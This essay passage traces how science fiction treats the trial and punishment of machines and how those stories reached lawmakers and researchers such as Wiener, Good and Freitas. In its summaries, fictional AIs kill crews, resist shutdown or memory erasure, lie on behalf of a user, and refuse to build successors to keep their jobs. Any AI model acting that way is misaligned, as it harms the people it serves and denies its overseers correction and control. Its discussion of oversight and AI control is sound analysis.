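The disadvantage of Kirk's method is that the machine decides how to carry out the sentence. M-5 turns itself off, but it also lowers the ship's shields just as Wesley is about to attack, which Spock takes to be an attempt at suicide. The *Enterprise* still has about twenty people aboard, and they would all have died for M-5's crime if Wesley had fired. Spock and Scott hurry to finish disconnecting it by hand. Kirk can't contact Wesley in time, so he leaves the shields down and correctly gambles that Wesley won't fire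 on a defenceless ship. Bowman is much more careful than M-5 about the safety of those aboard, even though he is the only one left. He disconnects HAL's dangerous functions and leaves the life support running.

Starfleet would also have to worry that an enemy could exploit a conscience like M-5's in a warship's computer. Kirk got M-5 to lower its shields in front of an armed opponent by asking it a few questions. An enemy captain who had lost a ship to M-5 in a real war could have asked the same questions, if M-5 was willing to talk to him. An intruder with the right key could also have disconnected HAL, but only after getting aboard *Discovery*.

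The characters in the episode treat Daystrom and M-5, the copy of his mind, differently. While trying to reason with M-5, Daystrom tells it, "We've murdered", and asks how they can repay that. Afterwards McCoy sedates him, puts him in restraints and arranges for him to go to a rehabilitation centre. Spock remarks that M-5 is in "approximately the same condition", but nobody suggests rehabilitating it. Daystrom had earlier objected to shutting M-5 down, saying that you don't shut a child off when it makes a mistake. He had a point, since a breakdown that excuses the original might also excuse the copy, although they could hardly have left M-5 running while they looked for a cure.

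The episode ends with Spock and McCoy teasing each other about computers. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *“The Ultimate Computer” went online 58 years ago* (2026) criticizes this as too cheerful because hundreds of their fellow officers have just died. Daystrom, the only person who had asked how anyone could make up for those deaths, is unconscious in sickbay.

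## Machines in court: who is punished when a robot does harm

No court tries M-5, HAL or Pimmy. M-5 sentences itself to death, Bowman dismantles HAL's memory, and the army sinks Pimmy in a river. In a few other stories, a robot or the people responsible for it go before a court or at least face possible legal action. The punishment falls on the robot in some of these stories and on its owner or manufacturer in others.

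### What punishment requires

A criminal court normally needs three things before it can sensibly punish someone. The person must have done something forbidden. They must have been at fault, usually by intending the harm or ignoring an obvious risk. The penalty must also be able to affect them, either by making them suffer or by leading them to act differently to avoid it. There is no point in trying a tree that falls on a man and kills him, because the tree was not at fault and no penalty could affect it in these ways.

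In 1959 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published a definition of punishment that many later writers used. In the central case, punishment is unpleasant, is for breaking a legal rule, and falls on the real or supposed offender. A legal authority imposes it, and human beings other than the offender carry it out on purpose. M-5's shutdown doesn't fit, because M-5 judges itself and carries out its own punishment, though Hart also allowed for less central cases.

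Of the justifications for punishment, retribution is the hardest to apply to a machine. A machine deserves to suffer only if it understood that it was doing wrong and could have done otherwise, and its lawyer can always argue that somebody else designed it.

The threat of punishment can deter a machine that doesn't deserve it, but only if the machine understands the threat and cares about it. Asimov's robots care about their own survival because of the Third Law. But a robot with all three Laws harms people only by mistake, through a defect, or because it sees no less harmful choice, and threatening it would prevent none of these. Threatening Sheckley's watchbirds would have made things worse, since they treated being switched off as murder. Destroying a robot might still deter its owner, who would lose an expensive possession and might supervise the next one more carefully.

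Incapacitation is much easier to justify because it doesn't require the machine to be guilty or to mind what happens to it. A city can take a bus with bad brakes off the road, for example. For the same reason, incapacitating a machine is often not punishment at all.

Alan Turing used "punishment" to mean a training signal rather than a legal penalty in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the paper that introduced what is now called the Turing test. He proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and teaching it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. These definitions, he wrote, "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He thought such signals could be only part of the teaching, because each one carries so little information. He gave the example of a child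 who had to learn a poem by guessing the text and was hit for every wrong guess, which would mean a great many blows.

A training signal of this kind can correct an innocent mistake just as well as a crime. A court that jailed people for mistakes they could not have avoided would be unjust, but nobody wrongs a chess program by giving a bad move a low score. The signal is also no longer needed once the behaviour changes, whereas believers in retribution think a completely reformed murderer still deserves punishment.

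### The robot as defendant

Magazine writers were putting robots on trial before the Second World War. *The Trial of Robot A-1*, an article about these stories, counts two robot trials in 1939. It also quotes the advertising line for one story, in which a metal man is on trial for his life: "But the State Claimed He Didn't Have One". The line is a joke, but the state's position is inconsistent. If the metal man has no life, the state can scrap him without a trial, but to convict him of a crime, it has to treat him as somebody who could be innocent.

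The better-known defendant is Adam Link, created by Otto Binder under the name Eando Binder, a pseudonym he had shared with his brother Earl. In "I, Robot" (*Amazing Stories*, January 1939), which is unrelated to Asimov's book of that title, Dr Charles Link builds Adam in his basement and teaches him to walk, talk and behave politely. A heavy object falls on Dr Link and kills him. His housekeeper assumes that the robot did it and sends for armed men, who hunt Adam and accidentally kill the doctor's dog. Adam then finds a copy of *Frankenstein* that Dr Link had hidden from him and begins to understand why people are afraid. He could get a hearing only by killing several people first, so he decides it isn't worth it, writes out his account and prepares to turn himself off. Nicoll (2017), in *Like a Mirror Held Before Me*, pointed out that Adam was unlikely to survive until a trial, let alone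 win one.

Adam Link does get a trial in "The Trial of Adam Link, Robot" (July 1939). The jury decides against him although the death was an accident, but he is eventually vindicated and freed. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, he changes his accusers' minds by risking his life to save a little girl from a car.

Adam remained familiar to readers in the following decades. EC Comics adapted three of the stories in the mid-1950s, and the magazine *Creepy* began a new series of adaptations in 1965. Binder also turned the stories into a paperback novel that year, which ends with Adam becoming a citizen.

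The television series *The Outer Limits* combined the first two stories in an episode broadcast on 14 November 1964 and changed the ending. Thurman Cutler, a retired lawyer, defends Adam on a charge of deliberately murdering Dr Link. Witnesses describe how Adam learned by trial and error, as a child does, so some of his apparently violent acts may only show that he didn't know his own strength. This is a good defence because it disputes the claim that he was at fault. The news that Adam has read *Frankenstein* defeats it, although a court would not normally treat reading a novel about a murder as strong evidence that the reader had committed one.

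The judge finds Adam guilty and orders his destruction. Outside the courthouse Adam breaks free, pushes a child out of the path of a truck, and is smashed to pieces. Cutler says bitterly that the terrible monster "won't ever harm anybody again".

Adam's rescue of a child is much better evidence that he isn't dangerous than that he is innocent of killing Dr Link, since a murderer could also save a child. It weakens the case for incapacitating him, but the case for retribution still depends on what happened to Dr Link. The people in Binder's version who change their minds after the rescue seem to have feared what Adam might do next, whatever the formal charge was.

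### The owner who keeps his property

The killer in Alfred Bester's "Fondly Fahrenheit" (*The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, 1954) never reaches a court, because its owner keeps moving it from planet to planet. The story opens with a search party looking for a missing girl in the rice fields of Paragon III. They find her murdered. Blood nearby doesn't clot, so it must have come from an android, an artificial person made of living tissue. One of the men objects that androids can't kill, and that the companies that make them guarantee this.

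The android belongs to James Vandaleur, a rich man's son who has no money left and no skills. As Personal Anthology's *‘Fondly Fahrenheit’ by Alfred Bester* explains, his only income comes from hiring the android out, and it goes mad whenever the temperature rises above 92.9 degrees Fahrenheit. If he hands it over to the police, he will have to support himself, so he changes his name, finds it another job, and somebody else dies. The android remarks that sometimes "it is a good thing to be property". One of the victims is a jeweller, Dallas Brady, whom it burns to death with molten gold.

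Vandaleur becomes more guilty with each death. He could reasonably have blamed the manufacturer for the first, because he had relied on its guarantee. After that, he knows what the android does and hires it out anyway. Similarly, the common law has long held the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does once he knows it is vicious. Until 1846, English law also had the deodand, a rule under which an object or animal that had caused a death was forfeit to the Crown, or its owner had to pay its value, even if he had done nothing wrong. Under this rule, Vandaleur would have lost the property he was protecting.

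The story first suggests that the android is a poor candidate for blame, then undermines that conclusion. If heat makes the android kill, its condition is closer to an illness or a faulty thermostat than to wickedness, and keeping it somewhere cool ought to be enough. But after the android dies in a fire, Vandaleur escapes to a cold planet with a cheap labour robot, the only kind he can now afford. The new robot starts to twitch and hum like the android, then goes off alone with a little girl, even though it is only 10 degrees.

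Bester also makes it hard to tell the owner from the machine. The narrator switches between "I" and "he", sometimes within a sentence, until it is unclear which of the two is speaking. A Personal Anthology says that the two are projecting their personalities onto each other, as married couples do, and that this isn't telepathy. One may have caught the madness from the other, but a court could convict Vandaleur without settling who caught it from whom, because he himself hid a killer and hired it out.

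The hunters stop the android but lose Vandaleur, so they incapacitate only half of the partnership. *Fondly Fahrenheit*, a short reference page on the story, highlights a passage near the end that includes the advice "You must own nothing but yourself". The advice fits Vandaleur, whose trouble comes from owning something he can't do without.

### The maker who gets sued

Asimov's "Galley Slave" (*Galaxy*, December 1957) is about a civil suit for money against a manufacturer. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov called it his favourite Susan Calvin story. He got the idea just after *Galaxy*'s editor phoned to ask for a story while Asimov was correcting the galleys, or printer's proofs, of a biochemistry textbook.

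U.S. Robots leases the robot EZ-27, or Easy, to Northeastern University for a thousand dollars a year. The company wants to get the public used to robots, which the law almost entirely bans on Earth. Easy corrects proofs perfectly. Thirteen professors vote to accept it and one, the sociologist Simon Ninheimer, votes against. Later he gives Easy the proofs of a book that has taken him eight years. When the book comes out, colleagues find that it misrepresents their work. On page 562, for example, it credits one of them with the claim that the police are the true criminals. Ninheimer sues the company for $750,000.

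According to Ninheimer, Easy told him that it changed the passages because they were unkind to certain groups of people, and the First Law forbade it to let those people come to harm. His lawyer concludes that U.S. Robots built a machine that was bound to rewrite books according to its own idea of what was right, and passed it off as a proofreader. If this were true, Easy would not be at fault, since it would have been working as designed, and the company would be liable for a design unsuited to the job. The company also leases its robots rather than selling them, so it still owns Easy and cannot shift the blame to a buyer.

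Calvin knows the story is false. Easy can correct grammar but can't judge whether a phrase in an advanced textbook would injure a section of society. Calvin is sure Ninheimer ordered it to make the changes and then keep quiet. Easy won't discuss the subject directly, but it hesitates more as her questions get closer to it, and she can measure the hesitation.

Proving this in court is much harder. A robot cannot legally testify, and the only experts on Easy's brain work for the defendant, so the judge has good reason to distrust them. The defence attorney also expects that a judge who has to choose between two seemingly impossible explanations will believe the man over the robot, because a scholar has no obvious reason to ruin his own reputation.

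Calvin and the attorney set a trap because they can't safely make Easy talk. Ninheimer had told Easy that he would lose his job if the robot revealed what he had done. Losing a job is harm to a human being, so the First Law strengthens his order to be silent, and U.S. Robots would damage Easy's brain if it tried to force an answer. The company can't argue that silence will hurt it either, because a corporation does not count as a person under the First Law.

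The attorney gets permission for Easy to attend as a spectator, supposedly for a demonstration. Then he calls Ninheimer as his own witness and politely asks how a few bad passages can be worth $750,000, when Ninheimer could not expect to earn more than $150,000 in the rest of his career. Ninheimer defends the figure by describing how completely he is ruined. He says sociologists will think him a fool for generations because some people will never believe that a robot made the changes.

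Easy now has to compare two harms to Ninheimer, who may lose his job if it speaks but will lose his reputation, his purpose in life and his good name after death if it stays silent. It stands up and tells the court that it inserted the passages. Ninheimer shouts that Easy was instructed to keep its mouth shut. The judge asks what the instruction was, and Ninheimer confesses.

Ninheimer could have saved himself by keeping quiet. Calvin visits him afterwards and explains that Easy was about to take all the blame and deny Ninheimer's involvement. Ninheimer hated robots and assumed that Easy would defend itself at his expense, as a person might. Calvin had guaranteed the attorney that he would make this mistake.

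The robot exposes the plaintiff by starting to tell a lie on his behalf. Blalock trusted Pimmy's diary as evidence, but a robot with the First Law would be a bad witness, because it would be ready to lie for anyone the truth would hurt, as Herbie did. The rule against robot witnesses is therefore sensible in Asimov's world, though it nearly lets a fraud succeed. The judge says he would have held the attorney in contempt for the trick if it had not prevented an injustice.

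Nobody formally punishes Ninheimer either. Calvin says the company will not sue him and will try to keep him out of prison for perjury because "We aren't vindictive", though she had been less forgiving with Herbie. Ninheimer has lost his career and money, but he brought that on himself, and he had been willing to give up his reputation to stop machines from taking over scholarship.

The lawsuit shows that a court needs to decide little about a robot's mind when the claim is only for compensation. Ninheimer has to prove that he suffered a loss and that the company is responsible for it. American law was making such claims easier in these years. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California ruled, in a case about a home power tool, that a manufacturer could be liable when a defective product injured someone, even if nobody proved that it had been careless.

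Another robot in the same collection does hurt a person. Lenny, in the 1958 story of that name, has roughly the mind of a baby, may eventually reach the level of a five-year-old, and can't be trusted to obey the First Law. Calvin doesn't want to destroy or repair it. She teaches it a few words and proposes that the company advertise the danger to attract adventurous young people to robotics. Her colleague Bogert suspects that she just wants to keep it, and he is probably right, because Lenny calls her "Mommie". Like the television Adam Link, Lenny has the strength of a machine and the understanding of a child, but its friend Calvin is much more powerful than Adam's.

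### Laws for washing machines

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem treated the subject as farce in "The Washing Machine Tragedy". The narrator, the space traveller Ijon Tichy, returns from his eleventh voyage and finds the newspapers full of the rivalry between two manufacturers, Nuddlegg and Snodgrass. Nuddlegg sells a washing machine that separates white laundry from coloured, washes, irons and mends it, embroiders the owner's monogram and sews uplifting mottoes onto the towels. Snodgrass responds with a machine that composes four-line verses to embroider. The firms keep outdoing each other until their machines can commit crimes, and legislators have to work out what kind of thing they are making laws for.

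Neither manufacturer meant to create a being that could stand trial. Each new feature is a selling point, and it would be hard to say which one made the washing machine a possible defendant. Legislators who wait for an obvious moment to act may therefore never see one.

The legislators' options also tend to lead from one to the next. They might begin by making the owner pay for whatever the machine does, but owners will object that the machine made its own decision. If the legislators then make the manufacturer pay, it will point out that the machine was harmless when it left the factory and has learned bad habits since. The remaining option is to punish the machine itself. They would have to let it own property before they could fine it, and a fair trial would require a lawyer and a chance of acquittal. The machine would then have many of the rights of a citizen, and somebody would ask why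 it still has to do housework. The legislators could avoid all this by banning intelligent appliances at the start, but that would mean banning something that customers like and that has not yet hurt anyone.

Lem's story is later than Binder's, Bester's and Asimov's. Telltale Books' *V (The Washing Machine Tragedy)* and BookBrainz's *V* both date its first appearance to 1963, in the Polish collection *Noc księżycowa* (Moonlit Night). Lem's *Mosógéptragédia*, a Hungarian translation that went online in 2012, names the same collection. The story is easy to date too early because it is the fifth in a numbered set of Tichy's memoirs, and Main's *Ze wspomnień Ijona Tichego, pt. 4*, an entry in a database of time-travel fiction, places the fourth in a book from 1961.

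### A penalty without a crime

In Simak's *All the Traps of Earth*, which Telltale Books dates to March 1960, a robot loses almost everything without being accused of a crime. Richard Daniel has worked for the Barrington family for six hundred years. When the last of them dies, he lists the contents of the house for auction and puts himself at the end, as "antiquated but in good repair". The law forbids a robot to live continuously for more than a hundred years, so before the sale technicians will erase his memories and give him a new body.

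The lawyer Richard Daniel consults can't see why he minds, since he will keep a basic sense of who he is, be more intelligent, and have no guilt or old loyalties to trouble him. Richard Daniel answers that his memories are the only thing of value he has and that he could not face being anybody else. Later, lonely and frightened on another planet, he wonders whether the lawyer was right. But he never had the choice, and the lawyer would surely not give up his own memories for a better body.

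The Barringtons used their political friends to break this law for five centuries, but the robot will be punished for it. The robot suspects that the law comes from human vanity, because people dislike the idea that a servant might outlive them by thousands of years. Robots are too valuable to scrap, so the law divides their lives into shorter ones instead. The robots have done nothing that deserves this or needs deterring, and the law doesn't protect anyone from danger.

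Dorothy Bailey could appeal against her dismissal, but Richard Daniel has no legal standing. The lawyer tells him that he is already violating the statute by having kept his memories too long, and he breaks more laws when he runs away. It is illegal for him to wear clothes or go out at night without a master's permission, and any citizen may stop him.

Erasing a robot's memory would be a strange punishment even if the robot were guilty. If the robot then remembers nothing of the crime and has a different character, retribution punishes someone who, in the sense that matters to Richard Daniel, did not do it. Erasure might work well as incapacitation, provided that the cause of the crime was in the robot's memories and not in its design.

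Richard Daniel escapes by clinging to the outside of a starship, which takes him to a planet where only robots live, and they do have courts. The clerk at his lodgings, Hubert, is in an ancient, battered body very like his own. A court found Hubert guilty of neglecting his work as a warehouse foreman and had his brain moved into the old body, which someone had found in a junkyard on Earth and brought back as a joke. He must do a dull job in it until the body is needed for another criminal.

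This is much closer to Hart's definition than anything that happens on Earth, except that the authorities are not human. Hubert has broken a rule, had a trial and received a penalty he dislikes. But there is only one old body, so the length of his sentence depends on when somebody else commits a crime. A lazy foreman could serve longer than a thief if crime was rarer during the foreman's sentence. The court's messenger says Hubert's sentence has run longer than the judge expected.

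Richard Daniel soon does something far worse than Hubert did. His ship explodes just after he has run out of the lodgings, and he is afraid that the robots will think he sabotaged it. He picks up a steel bar to kill Hubert, the only one who knows he is there. At the last moment he disables Hubert instead, using a new power to affect machines by thought, and hides him under a building. The messenger then mistakes Richard Daniel for Hubert and gives him Hubert's own former body, which the robots have repaired and modernised for the prisoner's release. Richard Daniel takes it and leaves the planet unpunished for the attack, although Hubert had served too long a sentence for neglecting his job.

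### Can a machine deserve its sentence?

A critic of all these trials could say that a machine cannot deserve anything. It does what its construction and experience cause it to do, and it chose neither, so any fault belongs to its maker or owner. If it has no feelings, a penalty takes nothing away from it, and the public is only pretending to do justice.

The argument about causes would excuse people too, because they don't choose their genes or their upbringing. Courts still blame an adult who can understand a rule and control his behaviour, and they excuse a small child or someone who is seriously insane. By the same standard, blaming a machine should depend on whether it has these abilities, and being built in a factory doesn't rule them out. Lenny clearly lacks them, but Bester's android may have them when the weather is cool.

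The argument about feelings is stronger. Easy tells Ninheimer that it finds his book pleasant. When he asks how a machine without emotion can say so, it explains that the words set up very little resistance in its circuits and that "pleasant" is a translation of this mechanical fact. If Easy has no feelings beyond this, it could receive one of Turing's punishment signals, but it is hard to see how anyone could make it suffer for a crime.

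Binder and Simak reply by giving their robots an inner life. Adam Link tells his own story, so readers know that he grieves for Dr Link and did not kill him. Richard Daniel loves his memories, plans a murder and later feels a twinge of guilt about Hubert. A robot like that could deserve punishment, as a person could. But readers know what these robots feel only because the author has told them. A real court would see a machine that talked about grief or guilt, and would have to decide whether it felt either. So the stories show what would follow if a machine were a person, but they are not evidence that one could be.

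The other replies don't depend on the robot being a person. Ninheimer's lawsuit would make as much sense if Easy were a faulty printing press, and Vandaleur would be just as guilty if he were renting out a savage dog. A court could also order a dangerous robot destroyed to protect the public, without claiming that it deserved this. But if Adam Link is a person, even that order would need far stronger evidence than a copy of *Frankenstein*.

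Treating a robot as a person also has disadvantages for the humans around it. It could no longer be anyone's property, and a guilty owner or maker might try to let it take the blame alone. A court that was unsure would be safest holding the people responsible first, as the law already could when these stories appeared. Lawyers took up the question of legal personality for machines later. The legislators on Simak's Earth get the benefits of both positions, since Richard Daniel can break the law by going for a walk but has "no rights at all."

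## How the stories reached scientists, lawyers and legislators

The best-documented case of a story about a computer changing real policy is that of the film *WarGames*, which President Reagan watched at Camp David on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for new video games dials into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war. A few days later Reagan described the plot at a meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's computers like that. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and telecommunications. The journalist Fred Kaplan traced this sequence in *Dark Territory* (2016).

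This link counts as a direct cause because there is a record of somebody acting on what he had seen. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had already written about the danger in 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him while they were working on the script. The film brought his warning to a president who had probably never read his papers. The directive was about keeping intruders out of computers. It did not address the other half of the plot, the possibility that a computer might carry on with a war after its operators wanted it to stop.

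No story about a thinking machine from the 1950s or 1960s has left such clear evidence of its influence. Sometimes a scientist or legislator cites a story but might well have reached the same view without it. More often, a later idea only resembles a story, and there is no record that one affected the other.

### Turing and Wiener cited older stories

Alan Turing spoke at least twice in 1951 about machines that might become more intelligent than people. In a lecture in Manchester, he said that such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He also said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, citing Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Sheckley's watchbirds also teach one another, but Turing had not published the lecture when Sheckley wrote his story, so the likeness is probably a coincidence.

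In a BBC radio talk the same year, Turing considered keeping the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought people would still feel greatly humbled. Wilks (2019) quotes this remark in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* and then turns to HAL as the most famous example from fiction. The comparison is apt, but Turing died almost fourteen years before the film opened, and nothing suggests that Kubrick had the talk in mind.

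Norbert Wiener made much more use of fiction. His article in the journal *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), came from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, a checkers program could already beat the man who wrote it.

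Wiener's main argument was that people may eventually understand anything a machine does, but the machine may have finished doing it by then. Operators who have a switch also need to know in time that they should use it. He compared operators without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. In "Watchbird", likewise, the engineers learn of each change of definition only when there is another victim.

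Wiener then used stories to illustrate the danger of literal-mindedness. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's modern equivalent is an automatic bottle factory that is told to maximise production and bankrupts its owner by making bottles no one will buy. His most serious example is a learning machine that directs a nuclear war after training on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win by those rules and destroy the country.

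Wiener cites these stories explicitly, but his argument doesn't depend on them, because the bottle factory and the war game make the same point as the monkey's paw. The stories he cites are also all older than electronic computers. He knew the science-fiction magazines, since he had published fiction under the name W. Norbert, but he did not mention "Watchbird" or any story like it. The documented influence is Wiener's on these writers. Poul Anderson had been reading him before writing "Sam Hall".

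Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats Wiener's article as the symbolic start of a new view of machines, which *2001* and the film of *Colossus* also expressed. This reasonably describes the mood of the decade, but the films came eight and ten years after the article, and Hong does not show that either drew on it. He also writes that "Asimov's fictional fear" had become real by the 1960s, which is unfair to Asimov, who invented the Three Laws because he was tired of stories based on that fear.

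### "A machine is not a genie"

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He attacked the fable directly, writing, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by the programmer's rules.

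Samuel was right that machines are not genies, but Wiener's argument didn't need a machine with a will. It needed only a machine that carries out an instruction thoroughly, because the trouble comes from the subsidiary intentions. The watchbirds' wish to survive is one of these. In Samuel's terms, it still belongs to the people who ordered them to prevent murder, but that would not have made the watchbirds less dangerous. The fables made Wiener's article easier to remember, but they were also easier for Samuel to criticize than the bottle factory example.

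Journalists cited magazine fiction more readily than either man did. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids in the "bombastic pages of today's science-fiction magazines". Burck then reassured his readers by citing Samuel, who told him that people would always remain in control because a machine could not improve itself until somebody had worked out how to instruct it. Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, but thought anyone building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

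The article supports this with an estimate, attributed to others, that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost a quintillion dollars. The arithmetic is wrong. Ten billion cells at 5 cents each, with a hundred connections per cell at 1 cent each, come to about $10.5 billion, which is less than the United States spent on the Moon landings. The real obstacle was that nobody knew how to connect the parts.

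In its introduction to *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, U.S. News & World Report asked whether the idea was "just science fiction". Wiener said the danger was real and came mostly from intellectual laziness. Samuel was never persuaded, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed but called Wiener's later worry about automation an "obsession".

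### I. J. Good takes science fiction seriously

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave science fiction more credit than any other scientist in this group did. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that this would lead to an "explosion". He expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and thought it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

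Good (1966) developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper usually dated to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job.

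Good explicitly cited fiction about controlling a machine more capable than its makers, but he didn't name the story or say that fiction had given him the idea. During the war, according to his obituary, *Professor Jack Good*, he and his colleague Donald Michie were already imagining machines that could learn. The fiction is therefore better evidence of who else was discussing the problem than of where Good got the idea.

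His proviso would also have worried Ali Othman, who in Asimov's story learns about the danger to Multivac only from Multivac itself. People can rely on a machine to explain how to control it only if it is already under enough control to tell the truth.

### What the advisers told Kubrick

The obituary also says, not quite accurately, that Arthur C. Clarke quoted Good's paper in *2001* to explain how HAL acquired a mind. In the novel, Good and Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, make an imaginary discovery in the 1980s about growing artificial brains. Clarke certainly knew their reputations, so the link from scientists to story is well documented, but he used their names to make HAL plausible, not to explain why it kills people.

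In interviews for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, Minsky said that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. Kubrick wanted the background to be accurate and asked, for example, whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that they would probably articulate well without understanding much of what they said. He also sketched a pair of mechanical hands for the ship's module, perhaps on the back of an envelope, and the film-makers built them to his drawing. His visit lasted about three days.

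David Stork, who made a documentary about HAL, says that nobody except Kubrick and Clarke had more influence than Minsky on the film's look and its vision of computing. Stork may be right about the look, but Minsky didn't know about HAL's breakdown, so it is hard to see how he could have shaped it.

Accounts of Good's contribution disagree about the date. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says that he went to Hollywood briefly in 1967, while the university's library blog puts the work before his move to America that July and says that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. Either way, he came too late to suggest that the computer should go mad. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* reports that on 31 August 1966 Kubrick wrote to a colleague to ask whether IBM, which was advising on the computer, knew that one of the film's main themes was "a psychotic computer". He didn't want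 the company to feel swindled.

Kubrick's team also interviewed Good for a prologue of scientists talking, which Kubrick cut. Good suggested in the interview that computers might have personality traits. Decades later he stood by this, complaining that his Windows 98 machine told lies and often forced him to shut it down improperly, which would count as neurotic in a human. His suggestion is closer to HAL than anything else the advisers are known to have said, but nobody has shown that it changed the script.

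### Lawyers ask whether a robot could be guilty

The philosopher Hilary Putnam opened "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" (1964) by recalling childhood hours spent with stories about rockets, robots and androids. He cited the genre as a whole. He concluded that no discovery could settle whether a robot was conscious, so people would have to decide, and he thought they should decide in the robot's favour. Freitas (1985), in *The Legal Rights of Robots*, calls Putnam the first to address robots' civil rights and quotes his remark that discriminating by the hardness of a robot's body would be "as silly as" discriminating by skin colour. Putnam's argument was about minds, and he did not discuss penalties.

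The Israeli political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig considered the legal status of AI in "Frankenstein Unbound" (1981). He introduced the problem with the golem of Jewish legend, Frankenstein's monster and Asimov's Laws. He then tried applying existing legal categories to AI, from faulty product and dangerous animal through slave, child and agent to full legal person.

Gemignani (1984), in *Laying Down The Law To Robots*, barely used fiction. He mentioned the "revolt of the robots" only to set it aside. He imagined a machine that reads a suspect's mind, convicts him and kills him painlessly on the spot. To counter the charge that he was making this up, he cited a trade newspaper's report on an "electronic jury". He did not cite Asimov, but he predicted that computers would design their successors until no scientist could understand them, which is very like what Vincent Silver tells Byerley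 in "The Evitable Conflict".

Gemignani brought up punishment while listing objections to a robot judge. A corrupt human judge can feel shame and lose his job, but unplugging a machine "causes the machine no pain". He spent more time on compensation, asking whether strict liability, the no-fault rule from California's power-tool case, would still be fair if robot pilots crashed much less often than human ones. Under that rule, a manufacturer that made flying safer overall could owe money for every crash a faulty robot caused.

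Freitas, a lawyer writing for law students, enjoyed the fiction more. He recommended the *Outer Limits* episode about Adam Link's trial and quoted the Three Laws in full, pointing out that a thief could use the Second Law to order a robot to steal. But his best questions came from how computers work:

- A robot commits a crime while running an aggressive program called Personality A, and the police catch it running the mild-mannered Personality M. Have they arrested the wrong defendant?
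- If a court convicts Personality A, must every other copy of it suffer the same punishment?
- Is it enough to delete the program and let the body go, or would that offend people's sense of justice?
- If a program has a right to life, may the authorities store it without running it? Freitas compares this to keeping a person in a permanent coma.

Freitas cited stories but also went beyond them. Ordinary criminal law assumes that punishing the guilty body also punishes the guilty mind. Adam Link's judge could assume this too, because nobody had a copy of Adam. Simak's robots separated mind from body by moving the brain of a convict, Hubert, into an old body, but there was still only one Hubert to punish.

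Freitas also described a lawsuit in which a story led directly to a ruling. The science-fiction writers Ben Bova and Harlan Ellison claimed that a television series, *Future Cop*, had infringed the copyright in their story "Brillo", and the judge held that copyright protects robot characters just as it protects human ones. He suggested that this might be the first time the law had equated robots with people. However, the ruling protected the two human authors and gave robots no rights.

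Meanwhile, real robots had begun to kill people. In 1979 a robot made by Litton Industries struck and killed a warehouse worker, and his family won $10 million from the company. Freitas joked that the robot "got off with a slap on the sensor". The court put liability on the humans who could pay, as a sensible court in Asimov's or Bester's world would have done.

Fiction seems to have had little effect on how judges picture robots. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) summarises a study by the law professor Ryan Calo of hundreds of American cases from about sixty years. Judges tended to think of a robot as a machine without discretion, and sometimes relied on a dictionary. One dictionary put before a jury defined a robot as an automaton that does hard work and, by extension, a person who works "mechanically and heartlessly". This definition is close to Čapek's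 original meaning and to the zombie version of Pimmy, but very different from HAL.

### The dispute over punishing AI now

Later legal scholars still use science fiction in their titles but argue mostly from criminal law. Gabriel Hallevy's "The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities" (2010), subtitled "From Science Fiction to Legal Social Control", discusses Asimov's Laws before arguing that a court could convict an AI system that met the same requirements as a human or a corporation. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch replied in part to such proposals in "Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction" (2019). They concluded that punishing an AI would be coherent, since the law already punishes corporations, which have no feelings either. But they thought the drawbacks would be too great and that legislators could fill most of the gaps in the law by changing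 the duties of the people involved.

In "AI Rights for Human Safety", first circulated in 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed deterring AIs from attacking people by giving them rights. They argued that an AI that owns nothing and cannot make contracts has little to lose by attacking people who might switch it off. If it could hold property and enforce agreements, it would have a reason to keep the peace. Their proposal would work only for a machine that wants something it might lose, so it would not have worked on Multivac.

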